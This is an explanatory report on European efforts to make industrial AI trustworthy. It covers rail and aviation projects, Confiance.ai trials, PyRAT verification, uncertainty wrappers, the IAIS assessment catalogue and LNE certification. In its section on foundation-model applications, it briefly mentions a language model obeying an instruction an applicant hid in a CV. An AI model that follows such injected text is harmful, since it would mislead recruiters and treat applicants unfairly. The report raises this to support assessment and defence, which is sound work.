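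The rail project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022 with partners including Fraunhofer IKS, worked on obstacle detection for driverless regional trains. Trains' long stopping distances make this task harder. At 100 km/h, a train that decelerates at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop, and at that distance a person fills only a few pixels of an ordinary camera image. Railway approval is also based on a stable design, whereas developers improve a neural network by retraining it. Siemens researchers therefore proposed a development process that repeats the safety checks for each new version. The process organises the evidence for approval but does not establish how many obstacles a train would miss.

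The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the aviation regulator, commissioned the MLEAP study from Airbus Protect, LNE and the software firm Numalis. The study, which ended in 2024, examined whether training data are complete and representative, whether a model's performance carries over to new data, and whether its output stays stable under small changes. The test cases included transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and collision avoidance. Because EASA could use the results directly in its guidance, MLEAP had a shorter route to official rules than the car and rail projects. The contractors already had ties through France's Confiance.ai programme, which LNE, Numalis and Apsys, a consultancy that later became part of Airbus Protect, had joined in 2021.

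### The industrial trials of Confiance.ai

IRT SystemX led Confiance.ai from January 2021 until the end of 2024. The programme's early press release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), gave a budget of €45 million over four years. Nine of the 13 founding partners were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the research bodies CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. The work began with six use cases, including weld inspection, the interpretation of aerial photographs, demand forecasts for liquid air, and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft.

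Air Liquide uses cameras and a neural network to count gas bottles stored outdoors. The network was trained mainly on sunny daytime pictures, and its performance dropped at night and in rain. IRT SystemX developed NeuralDE, a program that removes raindrops and snowflakes from each picture and converts night scenes to day before the network counts the bottles. The network therefore does not need to be retrained. According to IRT SystemX, NeuralDE halved the night-time counting error, raised accuracy above 98%, and is now part of Air Liquide's production pipeline.

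This is good evidence that a tool was used outside the laboratory, although the institute's brochure gives neither the starting error nor the number of pictures. It is weaker evidence about safety, because miscounting bottles doesn't injure anyone. The blade's manufacturer would also have to consider whether a program that cleans up pictures could erase part of a hand from the picture.

Renault's trial came closer to a safety decision. Renault had already shown that an AI system could check the welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers hesitated to use it on welds that an operator inspected, especially critical ones. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes how the partners evaluated the system's robustness and monitoring, and how well people could understand its decisions. This was the first end-to-end trial of the method. The paper does not give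 the number of bad welds the system missed before and after the trial.

Companies chose these problems and supplied the systems. This kept the research relevant to real factories, but it also let companies choose problems they expected to solve. The programme's closing white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), reports that the programme had more than 50 partners and did not address generative AI, although some of the results also apply to it. By its own count, Confiance.ai produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools, but these totals do not show whether engineers have followed the guidelines.

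### How PyRAT proves a property of a network

Testing shows what a network does with particular pictures, while formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a defined set, including untested ones. CEA has been developing a formal verification tool called PyRAT since 2019, and Confiance.ai's partners used it in their trials. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, revised September 2025) explains how the tool works.

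For pictures, the statement is usually local robustness. An engineer picks a picture x and a distance δ. The tool then tries to prove that the network N gives the same top answer for every picture x′ in which no colour value differs from the original by more than δ:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every colour value i, then N's top answer for x′ = N's top answer for x.

Cameras usually record each colour on a scale of 256 levels, so δ = 1/255 lets each value move one level up or down. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. With three possibilities for each, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible pictures, too many for any computer to test one by one.

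PyRAT instead processes the inputs all at once, as ranges. If one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 5, their sum lies between 4 and 7. Applying such rules layer by layer gives a range for each of the network's outputs. The calculation is fast but does not track how numbers depend on one another. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2.

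To keep these dependencies, PyRAT writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Mathematicians call the resulting shape a zonotope. Suppose the blade's network produces one score for "clear" and another for "person", and that the analysis gives

clear = 3e₁ + 2e₂ − 2

person = e₁ + 2e₂.

"Clear" can never score higher than "person", whatever the values of e₁ and e₂, because the score for "clear" minus the score for "person" is 2e₁ − 2, which lies between −4 and 0. Their separate ranges, −7 to 3 for "clear" and −3 to 3 for "person", overlap, so they aren't enough to rule out a higher score for "clear".

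The difficulty comes from units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input range is entirely positive or entirely negative, PyRAT can treat it exactly. If the range includes zero, PyRAT encloses the unit's bent graph in a straight band. For inputs x from −1 to 1, the band runs from x/2 to x/2 + 1/2. It contains every true output but also some impossible ones, such as −0.5. A large network has many such units, and the impossible outputs they add can make the final ranges too wide to be useful.

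If all outputs in the final ranges satisfy the property, PyRAT has proved it. If some do not, they may be outputs the network cannot produce, because the ranges are overestimates. The result is then "unknown" unless PyRAT finds an actual image that violates the property, which it searches for using random inputs and deliberate attacks. It can also divide the input range, or treat a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately, and analyse each part more precisely. For ReLU networks, this splitting would always give an answer eventually, but each split can double the number of cases.

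### How far the proofs reach

The method works much better when a network has few inputs. These are the best results that Lemesle and colleagues obtained on four tests:

| Test | Inputs | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 4 | 60 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 186 | 138 | 47 | 1 |
| Finding a failed mooring line on an offshore platform | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
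| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 100 | 32 | 12 | 56 |

Each photograph had a time limit of 100 seconds, and the network had 2.5 million parameters. PyRAT also ran that test on a graphics processor, which is faster but offers no control over how numbers are rounded. The tool's strict guarantee, which allows for rounding errors, applies only on ordinary processors, so those 32 results do not count as proofs in the strictest sense.

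ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, suits formal verification especially well because an existing look-up table defines which decisions are acceptable. Airbus and CEA worked on a hybrid system that uses neural networks only where PyRAT has verified them, and presented a way to certify it under ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation. The hybrid design resembles the advice in TR 5469 to supervise a network by conventional means. No comparable table exists for the blade's camera, because nobody can list every pattern of pixels that shows a person.

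Local robustness is a weaker substitute for correctness, because it requires only that a network's answer stay the same when the input changes slightly. A network that always answered "clear" would meet this requirement without ever detecting anyone. If a network already misses a man in a grey coat, a proof of robustness may establish only that it also misses him in slightly brighter light.

Developers can train a network in a way that makes proofs about it easier. Engineers in Confiance.ai did this with models trained on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Lemesle and colleagues report that the models were 95% accurate and that PyRAT proved them robust to small changes in more than 90% of the test pictures. Industrial partners considered even that picture size small.

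Training a network to withstand small changes to its input can reduce its accuracy. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes two networks of the same design for small photographs. One was right on 83.54% of the original photographs and provably right on 66.04% when each pixel value could change by two levels. For the other, which was trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%.

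The same annual competition provides the best outside comparison of PyRAT, because the organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. This suits safety work, where a false proof does more damage than an "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT came third of seven tools in 2025, settling 2,092 problems against the winner's 2,575. In 2026 it came third of 13, with 2,679 against 3,164. Eight of the other tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer that year, while the organisers listed none for PyRAT.

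CEA-List had ties to the competition beyond its own entry. One of its researchers co-wrote the 2026 report, and the institute helped pay for the computing in 2025. Participants also propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones count towards the main ranking. However, the organisers publish the result files, so outsiders can check the scores.

Vibecheck from Stony Brook University, which had not taken part in 2025, came second in 2026 and solved 3,108 problems. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from their instructions. Years of specialist programming may therefore give an institute less of a lead than they once did.

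Many of the competition's problems are much narrower than a safety engineer would need. One tests whether an object classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that an ordinary machine's vibration could exceed. The problem closest to the blade's camera uses a cut-down object detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels and requires at least one detection of the object to remain after small changes to the picture. Researchers need problems that their tools can solve, but these results are little evidence of how a full-size detector would perform in a dusty workshop.

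### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Fraunhofer IESE's uncertainty wrapper, which TR 5469 recommends in one sentence, estimates how likely a network is to be wrong in the current situation. Kläs and Sembach introduced it with traffic signs as their example. The wrapper does not need access to the network's internals, so a manufacturer can also use it with a supplier's model.

It covers three sources of error. The network may not have learned the task well enough. The input may be poor, for instance because of fog. Or someone may be using the network outside its intended scope, for instance by driving a car that reads German road signs into another country.

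To build a wrapper, engineers first define the error, such as reading a speed limit as a stop sign. They choose measurable conditions that make the error more likely, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. An algorithm then uses training data to build a decision tree that sorts situations into groups with similar error rates. One group might contain dark, rainy scenes with a clean lens. Domain experts can read the tree and object to a grouping that makes no sense.

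The engineers then run the network on fresh data and count its errors in each group. A small group might have few errors by luck, so they calculate an upper limit for each group's true error rate at a chosen level of confidence. During operation, the wrapper measures the conditions, finds the matching group and reports its limit. A separate check, for example of the car's GPS position, determines whether the network is being used within its intended scope. If the risk is too high, the car can slow down or ignore the reading.

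The amount of data determines how low the limit can be. If the network makes no errors on a group of n independent pictures, its true error rate for that group is below 1 − 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. For 200 pictures, this limit is about 3.4%. Lowering it to one in ten million, the proportion of dangerous approaches that the blade could tolerate, would take about 69 million error-free pictures in every group. A wrapper can therefore help determine when a system should operate more cautiously, but it cannot by itself show that a network reaches SIL 2.

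### The wrapper on traffic signs

A car reads the same sign many times as it approaches. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested how to combine those readings. The study used 1,307 series of German traffic sign pictures and added nine kinds of disturbance, such as rain, haze and motion blur, in combinations based on historical weather data and street locations.

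The network misread 7.89% of the pictures. Taking a majority vote over the pictures so far reduced the average error to 5.57%, and to 3.69% by the tenth picture. The new wrapper also took into account how often the earlier readings agreed and how certain they were. In 65.9% of cases it could report an error probability of at most 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. The original wrapper, which assesses each picture separately, could give its lowest error bound in only about half as many cases, and that bound was more than twice as high.

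The comparison with simpler ways of combining estimates is especially useful for the blade because it provides experimental evidence against assuming that five missed frames are independent. Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the error probabilities of successive readings, as if the errors were independent, made the system overconfident, because the same dirt or backlight spoils one picture after another.

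| How to combine the estimates | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Use the new wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The highest estimate is almost never overconfident, but a car that used it would often slow down for no reason.

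These results come from pictures with artificial rain and dirt. The researchers also used only pictures within the intended scope and left out the scope check, so the experiment does not show whether the wrapper would detect a foreign sign. The 99.9% also deserves some caution, because limits of this kind normally assume independent data. The calibration set consisted of 392 original series, each in 28 artificial versions, with ten pictures from each version. Pictures of the same sign tend to produce the same errors, so these nearly 110,000 pictures contain less evidence than the same number of independent pictures would.

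With a decision tree, a slight change in one condition, such as a little more rain, can move a picture into a group with a very different error rate. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) tried five ways to smooth these jumps in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. All five worked, but they were slower and harder to interpret than the original tree, and some components of the Brier score got worse.

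### What happened to the tools

Researchers have since applied the wrapper beyond traffic signs. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) worked with another Fraunhofer institute to apply it to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes work with the engineering company IAV on machine learning for vehicle control. Use by a paying industrial partner is better evidence of demand than another paper from the same institute, although it does not show that the vehicles became safer.

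The wrapper's developers can also contribute directly to standards. In UncertAInty, a 30-month project with funding from Germany's economics ministry, partners from industry, research and standardisation are working on ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification on measuring uncertainty in AI. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, the partners want to describe these uncertainties clearly and make them measurable. The public funding shows that the institute intends to influence the specification and has the staff time to try, though the committee may not adopt the wrapper's approach.

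Confiance.ai's tools passed to a new organisation, which Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales spent a year preparing. In September 2025 it became the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit body in Brussels. The association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports more than 30 member organisations, including research laboratories in eight countries. The association publishes Confiance.ai's methods and tools under open-source licences and helps members use them. One of its working groups organises contributions to ISO and CEN-CENELEC.

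The inherited tools differ in maturity and availability. DQM, which measures how well a dataset covers the intended conditions, is part of the engineering methods of Naval Group and Valeo. TADkit, which looks for anomalies in sensor readings, is at technology readiness level 3 of 9, which normally means an experimental proof of concept. PyRAT remains closed source, although CEA offers free licences for research and teaching.

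The association also runs open competitions. For one of them, a European carmaker provided pictures of welds and chose the qualities that counted towards an overall "trust score". Over several months and more than 1,000 submissions, the best score rose from 30 to 85. The carmaker's involvement made the task realistic, but the score reflects how the carmaker weighted those qualities. Repeated submissions can also produce systems that work better on the test than in the factory, unless the organisers hold back some data for the final evaluation.

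### Measuring the effect in service

None of the trials described here compares injuries or near misses at companies that followed a method with those at companies that did not. For rare accidents, such a comparison would take too many operating hours to be practical. Suppose machines built without a method have two dangerous failures per million hours, and the method halves that rate. A study with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 24 million operating hours, or about 2,700 machine-years, in each group.

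More frequent errors are easier to study. If a weld inspection system misses two bad welds in every 1,000 welds it checks and a new method reduces this to one, the same calculation requires about 24,000 welds in each group. A car factory could collect that many quickly, but someone would still have to check them independently, for example with ultrasound. Both groups would also need the same amount of extra engineering time, because otherwise an improvement might come mostly from the additional attention rather than the method.

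## Case reports: assessment catalogues and certificates in use

Error rates and robustness proofs describe one component. Someone approving or buying a whole AI system also wants to know whether staff can overrule it, whether it leaks personal data and whether it treats people fairly. Several institutes have written procedures for examining complete systems, and some sell these examinations. A report on one examination can show that the procedure works on a real system and which faults it finds. It is weak evidence of how often systems fail, and even weaker evidence of whether the procedure has influenced a law or a standard.

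### The IAIS catalogue, step by step

Fraunhofer IAIS published its assessment catalogue in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. An assessment catalogue is a structured list of risks, criteria and required evidence for examining an AI application. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is about 160 pages long and addresses both developers and outside assessors.

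The assessment begins with a profile of the application: its task, its inputs and outputs, where people will use it, where they should not, and whether it keeps learning in operation. The assessor must also define what belongs to the application. In the catalogue, an application consists of a model and the software that works directly with it. For a car's pedestrian detector, this includes the modules that check the detector's outputs for consistency but not the route planner. The catalogue leaves general code quality and hardware security to existing standards.

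The assessor then rates how much protection the application needs in each of six dimensions. The rating is low, medium or high, depending on the damage a failure could do. For a tool that screens job applications, the ratings might look like this:

| Dimension | Question about the screening tool | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does it put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage? | High |
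| Autonomy and control | Can recruiters overrule it, and can applicants complain? | High |
| Transparency | Can anyone explain why it rejected a person? | Medium |
| Reliability | Does it cope with an unusual CV? | High |
| Safety and security | Could an applicant manipulate it? | Medium |
| Data protection | Could it reveal one applicant's details to another? | High |

If a dimension is rated low, its examination ends there. Reliability can never be rated low, because if errors did not matter, a program that gave random answers would do just as well.

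For every other dimension, the assessor derives objectives from the risks and criteria from the objectives. The criteria should be measurable where possible. The developer then argues from evidence about the data, the model, the surrounding software and the operation of the system back to the risks. Depending on the measure, this evidence is a written explanation, a test report, a process description, or a combination. A system that misses a criterion does not automatically fail. The assessor records the gap and judges whether the remaining risk in the dimension is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable.

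The last step is to compare the dimensions. The verdict is positive if every risk is negligible, and it cannot be positive if any risk is unacceptable. In other cases, the developer has to show that the remaining risks are hard to avoid because reducing them would make something else worse.

The catalogue's procedure sets no numerical minimum that every application must reach. IEC 61508 gives engineers a table of failure rates, but Poretschkin and colleagues argue that a threshold suitable for one AI application would be too lax or too strict for another. They give the example of machine translation, where a German standardisation roadmap recommended a quality score of at least 35 out of 100 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

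The catalogue resembles the AI Act in places, but this is weak evidence that it shaped the Act, because some of the similarities come from the EU's influence on the institute. The catalogue's six dimensions are adapted from guidelines that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued in 2019. The German edition appeared three months after the Commission proposed the Act, and its documentation was written to match much of what the proposal required.

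### A recruitment tool with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs. The screening tool selects 30% of group A and 21% of group B for an interview. Experienced recruiters, who have not seen the tool's choices, consider 400 applicants in group A and 280 in group B qualified. All numbers in this example are invented.

The catalogue requires the user to choose a formal definition of fairness and justify the choice. An appendix lists 19 definitions, including the four in this table:

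| Definition | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants selected | 30% | 21% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 5.8% |

The tool is perfectly fair by two of these definitions. A developer could reasonably choose equal opportunity because a qualified person has the same chance of being selected in either group. A rejected applicant from group B could reply that the comparison depends on the recruiters' idea of who is qualified. If the recruiters overlooked 120 qualified people in group B and the tool selected none of them, it selected only 42% of that group's qualified applicants.

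Choosing a different definition later does not remove the problem. The company could select 90 more people from group B, so that it selects 30% of each group. If half of those 90 are qualified, the tool finds 76% of the qualified applicants in group B but 60% in group A. Among the people selected from group B, the share who are qualified drops from 80% to 71%. As long as the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, no tool that makes mistakes can satisfy all four definitions.

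The user must also set a target interval for the chosen metric. The tool passes if the company allows selection rates to differ by up to ten percentage points, but fails if the limit is five. The company could also consider the ratio of the two rates, 0.7. As a rule of thumb, American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the catalogue does not impose that figure either.

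A smaller test also makes the measured difference less certain. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 13 points, but with 100 in each group and the same selection rates, it runs from about −3 to 21 points, so the company could not be sure that the tool disadvantages group B. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the target applies to the measured difference or to the upper end of the interval.

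Other dimensions complicate the decision. To calculate selection rates by group, the company has to know each applicant's group, but data protection is a reason not to collect that information. A simpler model might let recruiters explain each rejection, but it might also select fewer suitable applicants. Poretschkin and colleagues discuss the same conflict in credit scoring and consider that a loss of performance may be acceptable if it lets experts interpret the model.

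Two careful assessors could follow the catalogue and reach opposite verdicts on the tool. An assessor who considers the nine-point gap unacceptable must fail the tool, however well it does elsewhere, while one who considers the gap serious but hard to avoid can pass it.

The catalogue sets no fixed limit. This is a real weakness in a document meant to support certification, although a fixed limit would only have hidden the underlying disagreement. The catalogue's main protection is that the developer must write down the metric, the interval and the reasons for both, so that others can challenge them. That works only if someone other than the company and its assessor can read them.

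### Applications built on foundation models

If the company replaces its screening tool with a general language model that summarises CVs and answers recruiters' questions about them, it is using a foundation model, roughly equivalent to a general-purpose model in the AI Act. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) extends the IAIS catalogue to such cases.

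They compare this to software development. A team that lets a model write some of its code still tests the finished program against the specification. Similarly, an assessor can test the finished recruitment application regardless of which model it contains.

Mock and colleagues give three reasons why an assessor cannot establish trustworthiness for the model alone. First, evidence for a model with an open-ended set of tasks can never be complete. Second, improving one dimension of trustworthiness can harm another, and only the application determines which matters more. Third, the same function can carry very different risks. A camera that recognises people might switch on a porch light, or it might have to keep a driverless train from hitting someone, as in the safe.trAIn project.

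The procedure has six steps. Developers define the task and the permitted inputs, analyse the risks and choose metrics, select a foundation model, select data, build and test the application, and monitor it in use. Public benchmarks help developers choose a model but are less useful for the final test, because a model that summarises news articles well may miss the important clause in a legal text or a call for tenders.

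Mock and colleagues say that the software that reads application documents must be fair and protect confidentiality, and that its model must not invent certificates or work experience. The company could test the last requirement by asking the model about a certificate in each of 500 CVs that do not list one. If the model never invents a certificate, the company can be 95% confident that it would invent one in less than about 0.6% of similar cases, provided the CVs are independent and typical. The company would have to repeat the test after every update to the model, as with a retrained network.

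Judging only applications, however, is an inefficient way to find flaws in the underlying model. If a model follows an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV, every recruitment tool built on that model may have the same weakness, and hundreds of companies would have to discover it separately, usually without access to the training data. Mock and colleagues accept that the model needs its own examination, but they expect its provider to cooperate only under pressure from regulators or the market. They regard the provider's own safety training as useful but insufficient.

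A broader difficulty is that the first step requires a defined task and range of inputs. A CV reader can meet this requirement, but the use of an agent that reads email, searches the web and makes purchases for its user is hardly better defined than that of the model inside it. The paper lists autonomous agents among the risks, but its procedure suits narrower products better.

### A trial on an art installation

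The most detailed public trial of the catalogue took place outside Fraunhofer. In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify software that recognises emotions in faces. The researchers work at Graz University of Technology and the Know Center, a publicly supported research company also in Graz.

The software was part of RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam films the viewer's face, and the plot changes according to whether the network detects anger, fear, calm or surprise. The network has 15,640 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers chose it because its code was public and it was part of a complete system that people had used.

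The installation's creators had not disclosed the exact trained model, so the researchers assumed it was the standard version from EmoPy, an open-source collection of emotion recognition networks. They also had to assume which four emotions it targeted. Former developers answered some questions, but nobody maintained the system any longer.

The longer version of the study, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), rates two of the six dimensions low (transparency, and safety and security) and the other four medium. The researchers examined two of those four, reliability and fairness. They found that the system performed well enough for its purpose and could be certifiable for reliability with better documentation and robustness tests. It was not certifiable for fairness without major improvements, because its developers had not defined which groups might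 be at a disadvantage or chosen a metric.

This negative result is useful because it shows that outsiders can work from the published text and that a system can fail an assessment based on the catalogue. But the system failed because documents were missing. Autischer and colleagues did not measure whether the network made more mistakes with some faces than with others, so they never had to choose a metric and threshold, which was the difficulty in the recruitment example.

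The assessment also did not improve the system, since there was no team to make changes. In an ordinary certification, the developers would have received the list of defects, corrected them and returned for reassessment. The researchers found the overview of the system's life cycle especially helpful, but found the process time-consuming and some questions nearly redundant. They suggested adding technical checks, because the catalogue relies on documentation rather than direct examination of the code.

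The ratings also differ from European law. The AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but the researchers rated its need for protection in this installation as medium at most. The catalogue ratings measure how much harm this particular film could do to its viewers, while the Act assigns the whole category to a risk class, so a company cannot infer its legal duties from its ratings.

The catalogue has also been tried with companies. In its foreword, Andreas Pinkwart, then economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, wrote that IAIS had already used it successfully in pilot assessments. He named no company and gave no findings, so his statement confirms only that the pilots took place.

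### LNE, MISSION KI and the testing facilities

Companies can also have their development process certified, apply a voluntary quality standard, or buy tests from facilities that the EU helps to fund. These routes differ in what they examine and in how much anyone can learn about their use:

| Route | Object | Examiner | Result | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIS catalogue | One AI application | Its developer or an outside assessor | Documented judgement | The Graz trial; company pilots without names |
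| LNE process certification | A company's way of developing and maintaining AI | LNE | Certificate valid for three years, with yearly audits | Three clients on LNE's website |
| MISSION KI quality standard | Low-risk AI systems | Not specified in IAIS's summary | Voluntary quality label | No figure in IAIS's summary |
| Testing and experimentation facilities | The customer's product or process | Partner organisations such as LNE | Depends on the service | Lists of services, without user numbers |

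LNE began work on its certification in 2020. It convened a working group of developers, evaluators and users, held a public consultation and tested the rules in mock audits. The certificate covers machine learning in any sector, including systems that combine it with rules written by experts. According to LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, auditors examine the design, development, evaluation and maintenance processes.

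According to the French AI news site ActuIA, LNE verifies how a company works, not the results it obtains. Agnes Delaborde, who heads LNE's department for evaluating AI, stated in her slides *AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023) that the certificate is not meant to certify the product itself. She saw the differences between sectors, the cost of testing and the available test methods as obstacles to certifying products.

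For the recruitment tool, an LNE auditor would check that the developer had agreed acceptance criteria with the customer, looked for possible biases, assigned development and evaluation to different people, and tested the tool in real conditions. The auditor would not decide whether selection rates of 30% and 21% are fair. A company with excellent procedures could therefore hold the certificate and sell a tool that many people consider discriminatory, as long as its customer had agreed to the criteria.

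The audit has two stages, a review of the application and a visit to the company. Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement and assess what the company has done about it. A separate committee makes the final decision. The certificate does not replace the quality management system that the AI Act requires, for which Europe now has its own standard, EN 18286.

The three clients on LNE's website are the road builder Colas, the data laboratory of the bank Crédit Agricole, and Axionable, a consultancy with about 50 employees. Colas says the certificate reassured potential customers, Crédit Agricole's team considers it an essential part of preparing for the AI Act, and Axionable reports competitive advantages. None mentions a fault the auditors found or a change it made to its systems as a result. LNE, which has tested AI systems for over ten years, also reports more than 900 evaluations,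 but these are tests, not certificates.

MISSION KI, a German initiative, deals with systems that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* describes the institute as scientific partner in developing a voluntary minimum standard. The other partners are PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, VDE, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and CertifAI, several of which sell testing, auditing or certification services. The standard is compatible with the AI Act and gives companies a way to stand out from competitors. Because it is voluntary, its success depends largely on whether customers ask for the label.

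The EU and its member states fund testing and experimentation facilities for farming and food, health care, manufacturing and cities. The facilities give companies access to laboratories, test sites and specialists, so they don't apply one common procedure. In the farming network, agrifoodTEF's *Certification of AI processes by LNE* offers the certificate described above. A separate listing, *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*, offers an audit against the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. LNE can carry out this audit at the customer's premises.

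The listings give a maker of weeding robots a convenient way to find an assessor. As evidence of the institutes' reach, they show that public money has given LNE a new sales channel, but not how many companies have used it.

### When the assessor also gives advice

Assessors who helped build a system, or hope to sell its owner more help, have a reason to be lenient. They may also be judging measures they recommended themselves. Financial auditing had this problem on a large scale, and after the Enron scandal American law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

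Both IAIS and LNE offer assistance and assessment. IAIS helps clients analyse legal requirements and builds technical safeguards into their systems. It also assesses systems and gives the client a "scientific evaluation report". Maximilian Poretschkin, the catalogue's first author, heads the department that provides these services. LNE's case is more sensitive because it issues certificates. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* offers applicants help understanding and implementing the standard, as well as a trial audit beforehand "to optimise your chances of success". It presents the combination of technical assistance, evaluation and certification as an advantage no other French organisation can match.

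None of this shows that either institute has approved a system it should have rejected. IAIS may advise one client and assess another, and its report is not a certificate. LNE offers the preparation for ISO 42001 but does not mention a similar service in its description of the process certificate. A trial audit that only lists defects also compromises independence less than designing the remedy would.

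Having the same people do both jobs makes sense because engineers who build safeguards know where they tend to fail, and Europe has few specialists who can examine a neural network. LNE's main protection is that the committee, not the auditor, makes the decision. This protects better against an auditor who has become too friendly with a client than against a shared interest in revenue, because committee and auditor belong to the same certification business.

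ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits them from providing consultancy on such systems but allows general training. Whether preparatory help is allowed depends on how specific the advice is. The AI Act prohibits notified bodies from activities that could compromise their independence, consultancy in particular. An institute that wanted to become a notified body would have to organise its advisory work accordingly. The Act places no such restriction on someone who writes a voluntary assessment report.

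A related problem arises when future customers help write the rules. According to ActuIA, LNE's working group had 13 members, including Axionable. Axionable later received the first certificate. Standards work usually depends on companies that know the subject, and a member that helped write demanding requirements may well be the first to meet them. But Axionable's certificate is weak evidence of how the scheme would treat a company that had no part in designing it.

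### Volunteers, refusals and later incidents

Every company in these reports chose to take part. Firms with orderly documentation have the most reason to volunteer for an audit, while a firm that suspects its tool discriminates can stay away. The certified companies may therefore have been better than average before the audit, so their later record could not by itself show that certification improved anything.

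Failures rarely become public. LNE names satisfied clients, but without the number of applications, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the audit is. The clearest public negative verdict, on the art installation, concerned an abandoned system with no owner to object. Commercial clients normally pay for confidentiality, so an institute has a legitimate reason not to discuss individual cases. It could still publish totals, such as how many applicants failed, which requirements they most often missed and how many corrected the defects.

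What happens after certification is even harder to trace. LNE's yearly audits cover maintenance and customer feedback, so its auditors may well hear of problems, and under the IAIS catalogue, developers should plan for monitoring. But an application can pass the IAIS assessment before anyone has used it, based on planned processes. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend that an assessment during operation check whether those processes exist and work. For the recruitment tool, that would mean recalculating the selection rates after a year of real job applications.

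None of the published cases follows a system long enough to compare the assessment result with later complaints or accidents. The AI Act could make this comparison easier because it requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. If those reports also included who had assessed the system and by what method, researchers could at least check whether certified systems appear in them less often than expected from their market share.

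## Documents: from national roadmaps to the AI Act's standards

If an institute shaped a law or a standard, its idea should appear first in its own work and later in the official text, ideally in similar wording and with no older source that both could have used. Institute staff helped write several of the documents that led from the EU's first expert advice on AI to the AI Act's standards, so these documents can be compared with the institutes' earlier work. However, when dozens of people write a text, it is seldom clear whose ideas made it into the final version.

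### The High-Level Expert Group

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its 52 members included two from the institutes, Wilhelm Bauer of Fraunhofer's institute for industrial engineering and Philipp Slusallek, a computer graphics researcher at DFKI. Most of the others came from universities, companies, consumer organisations, trade unions and campaign groups.

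The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Four of them (human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency) have clear counterparts among the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act leaves the requirement on social and environmental wellbeing largely to voluntary codes. The Act's preamble refers to the guidelines, so their influence on the law is well documented.

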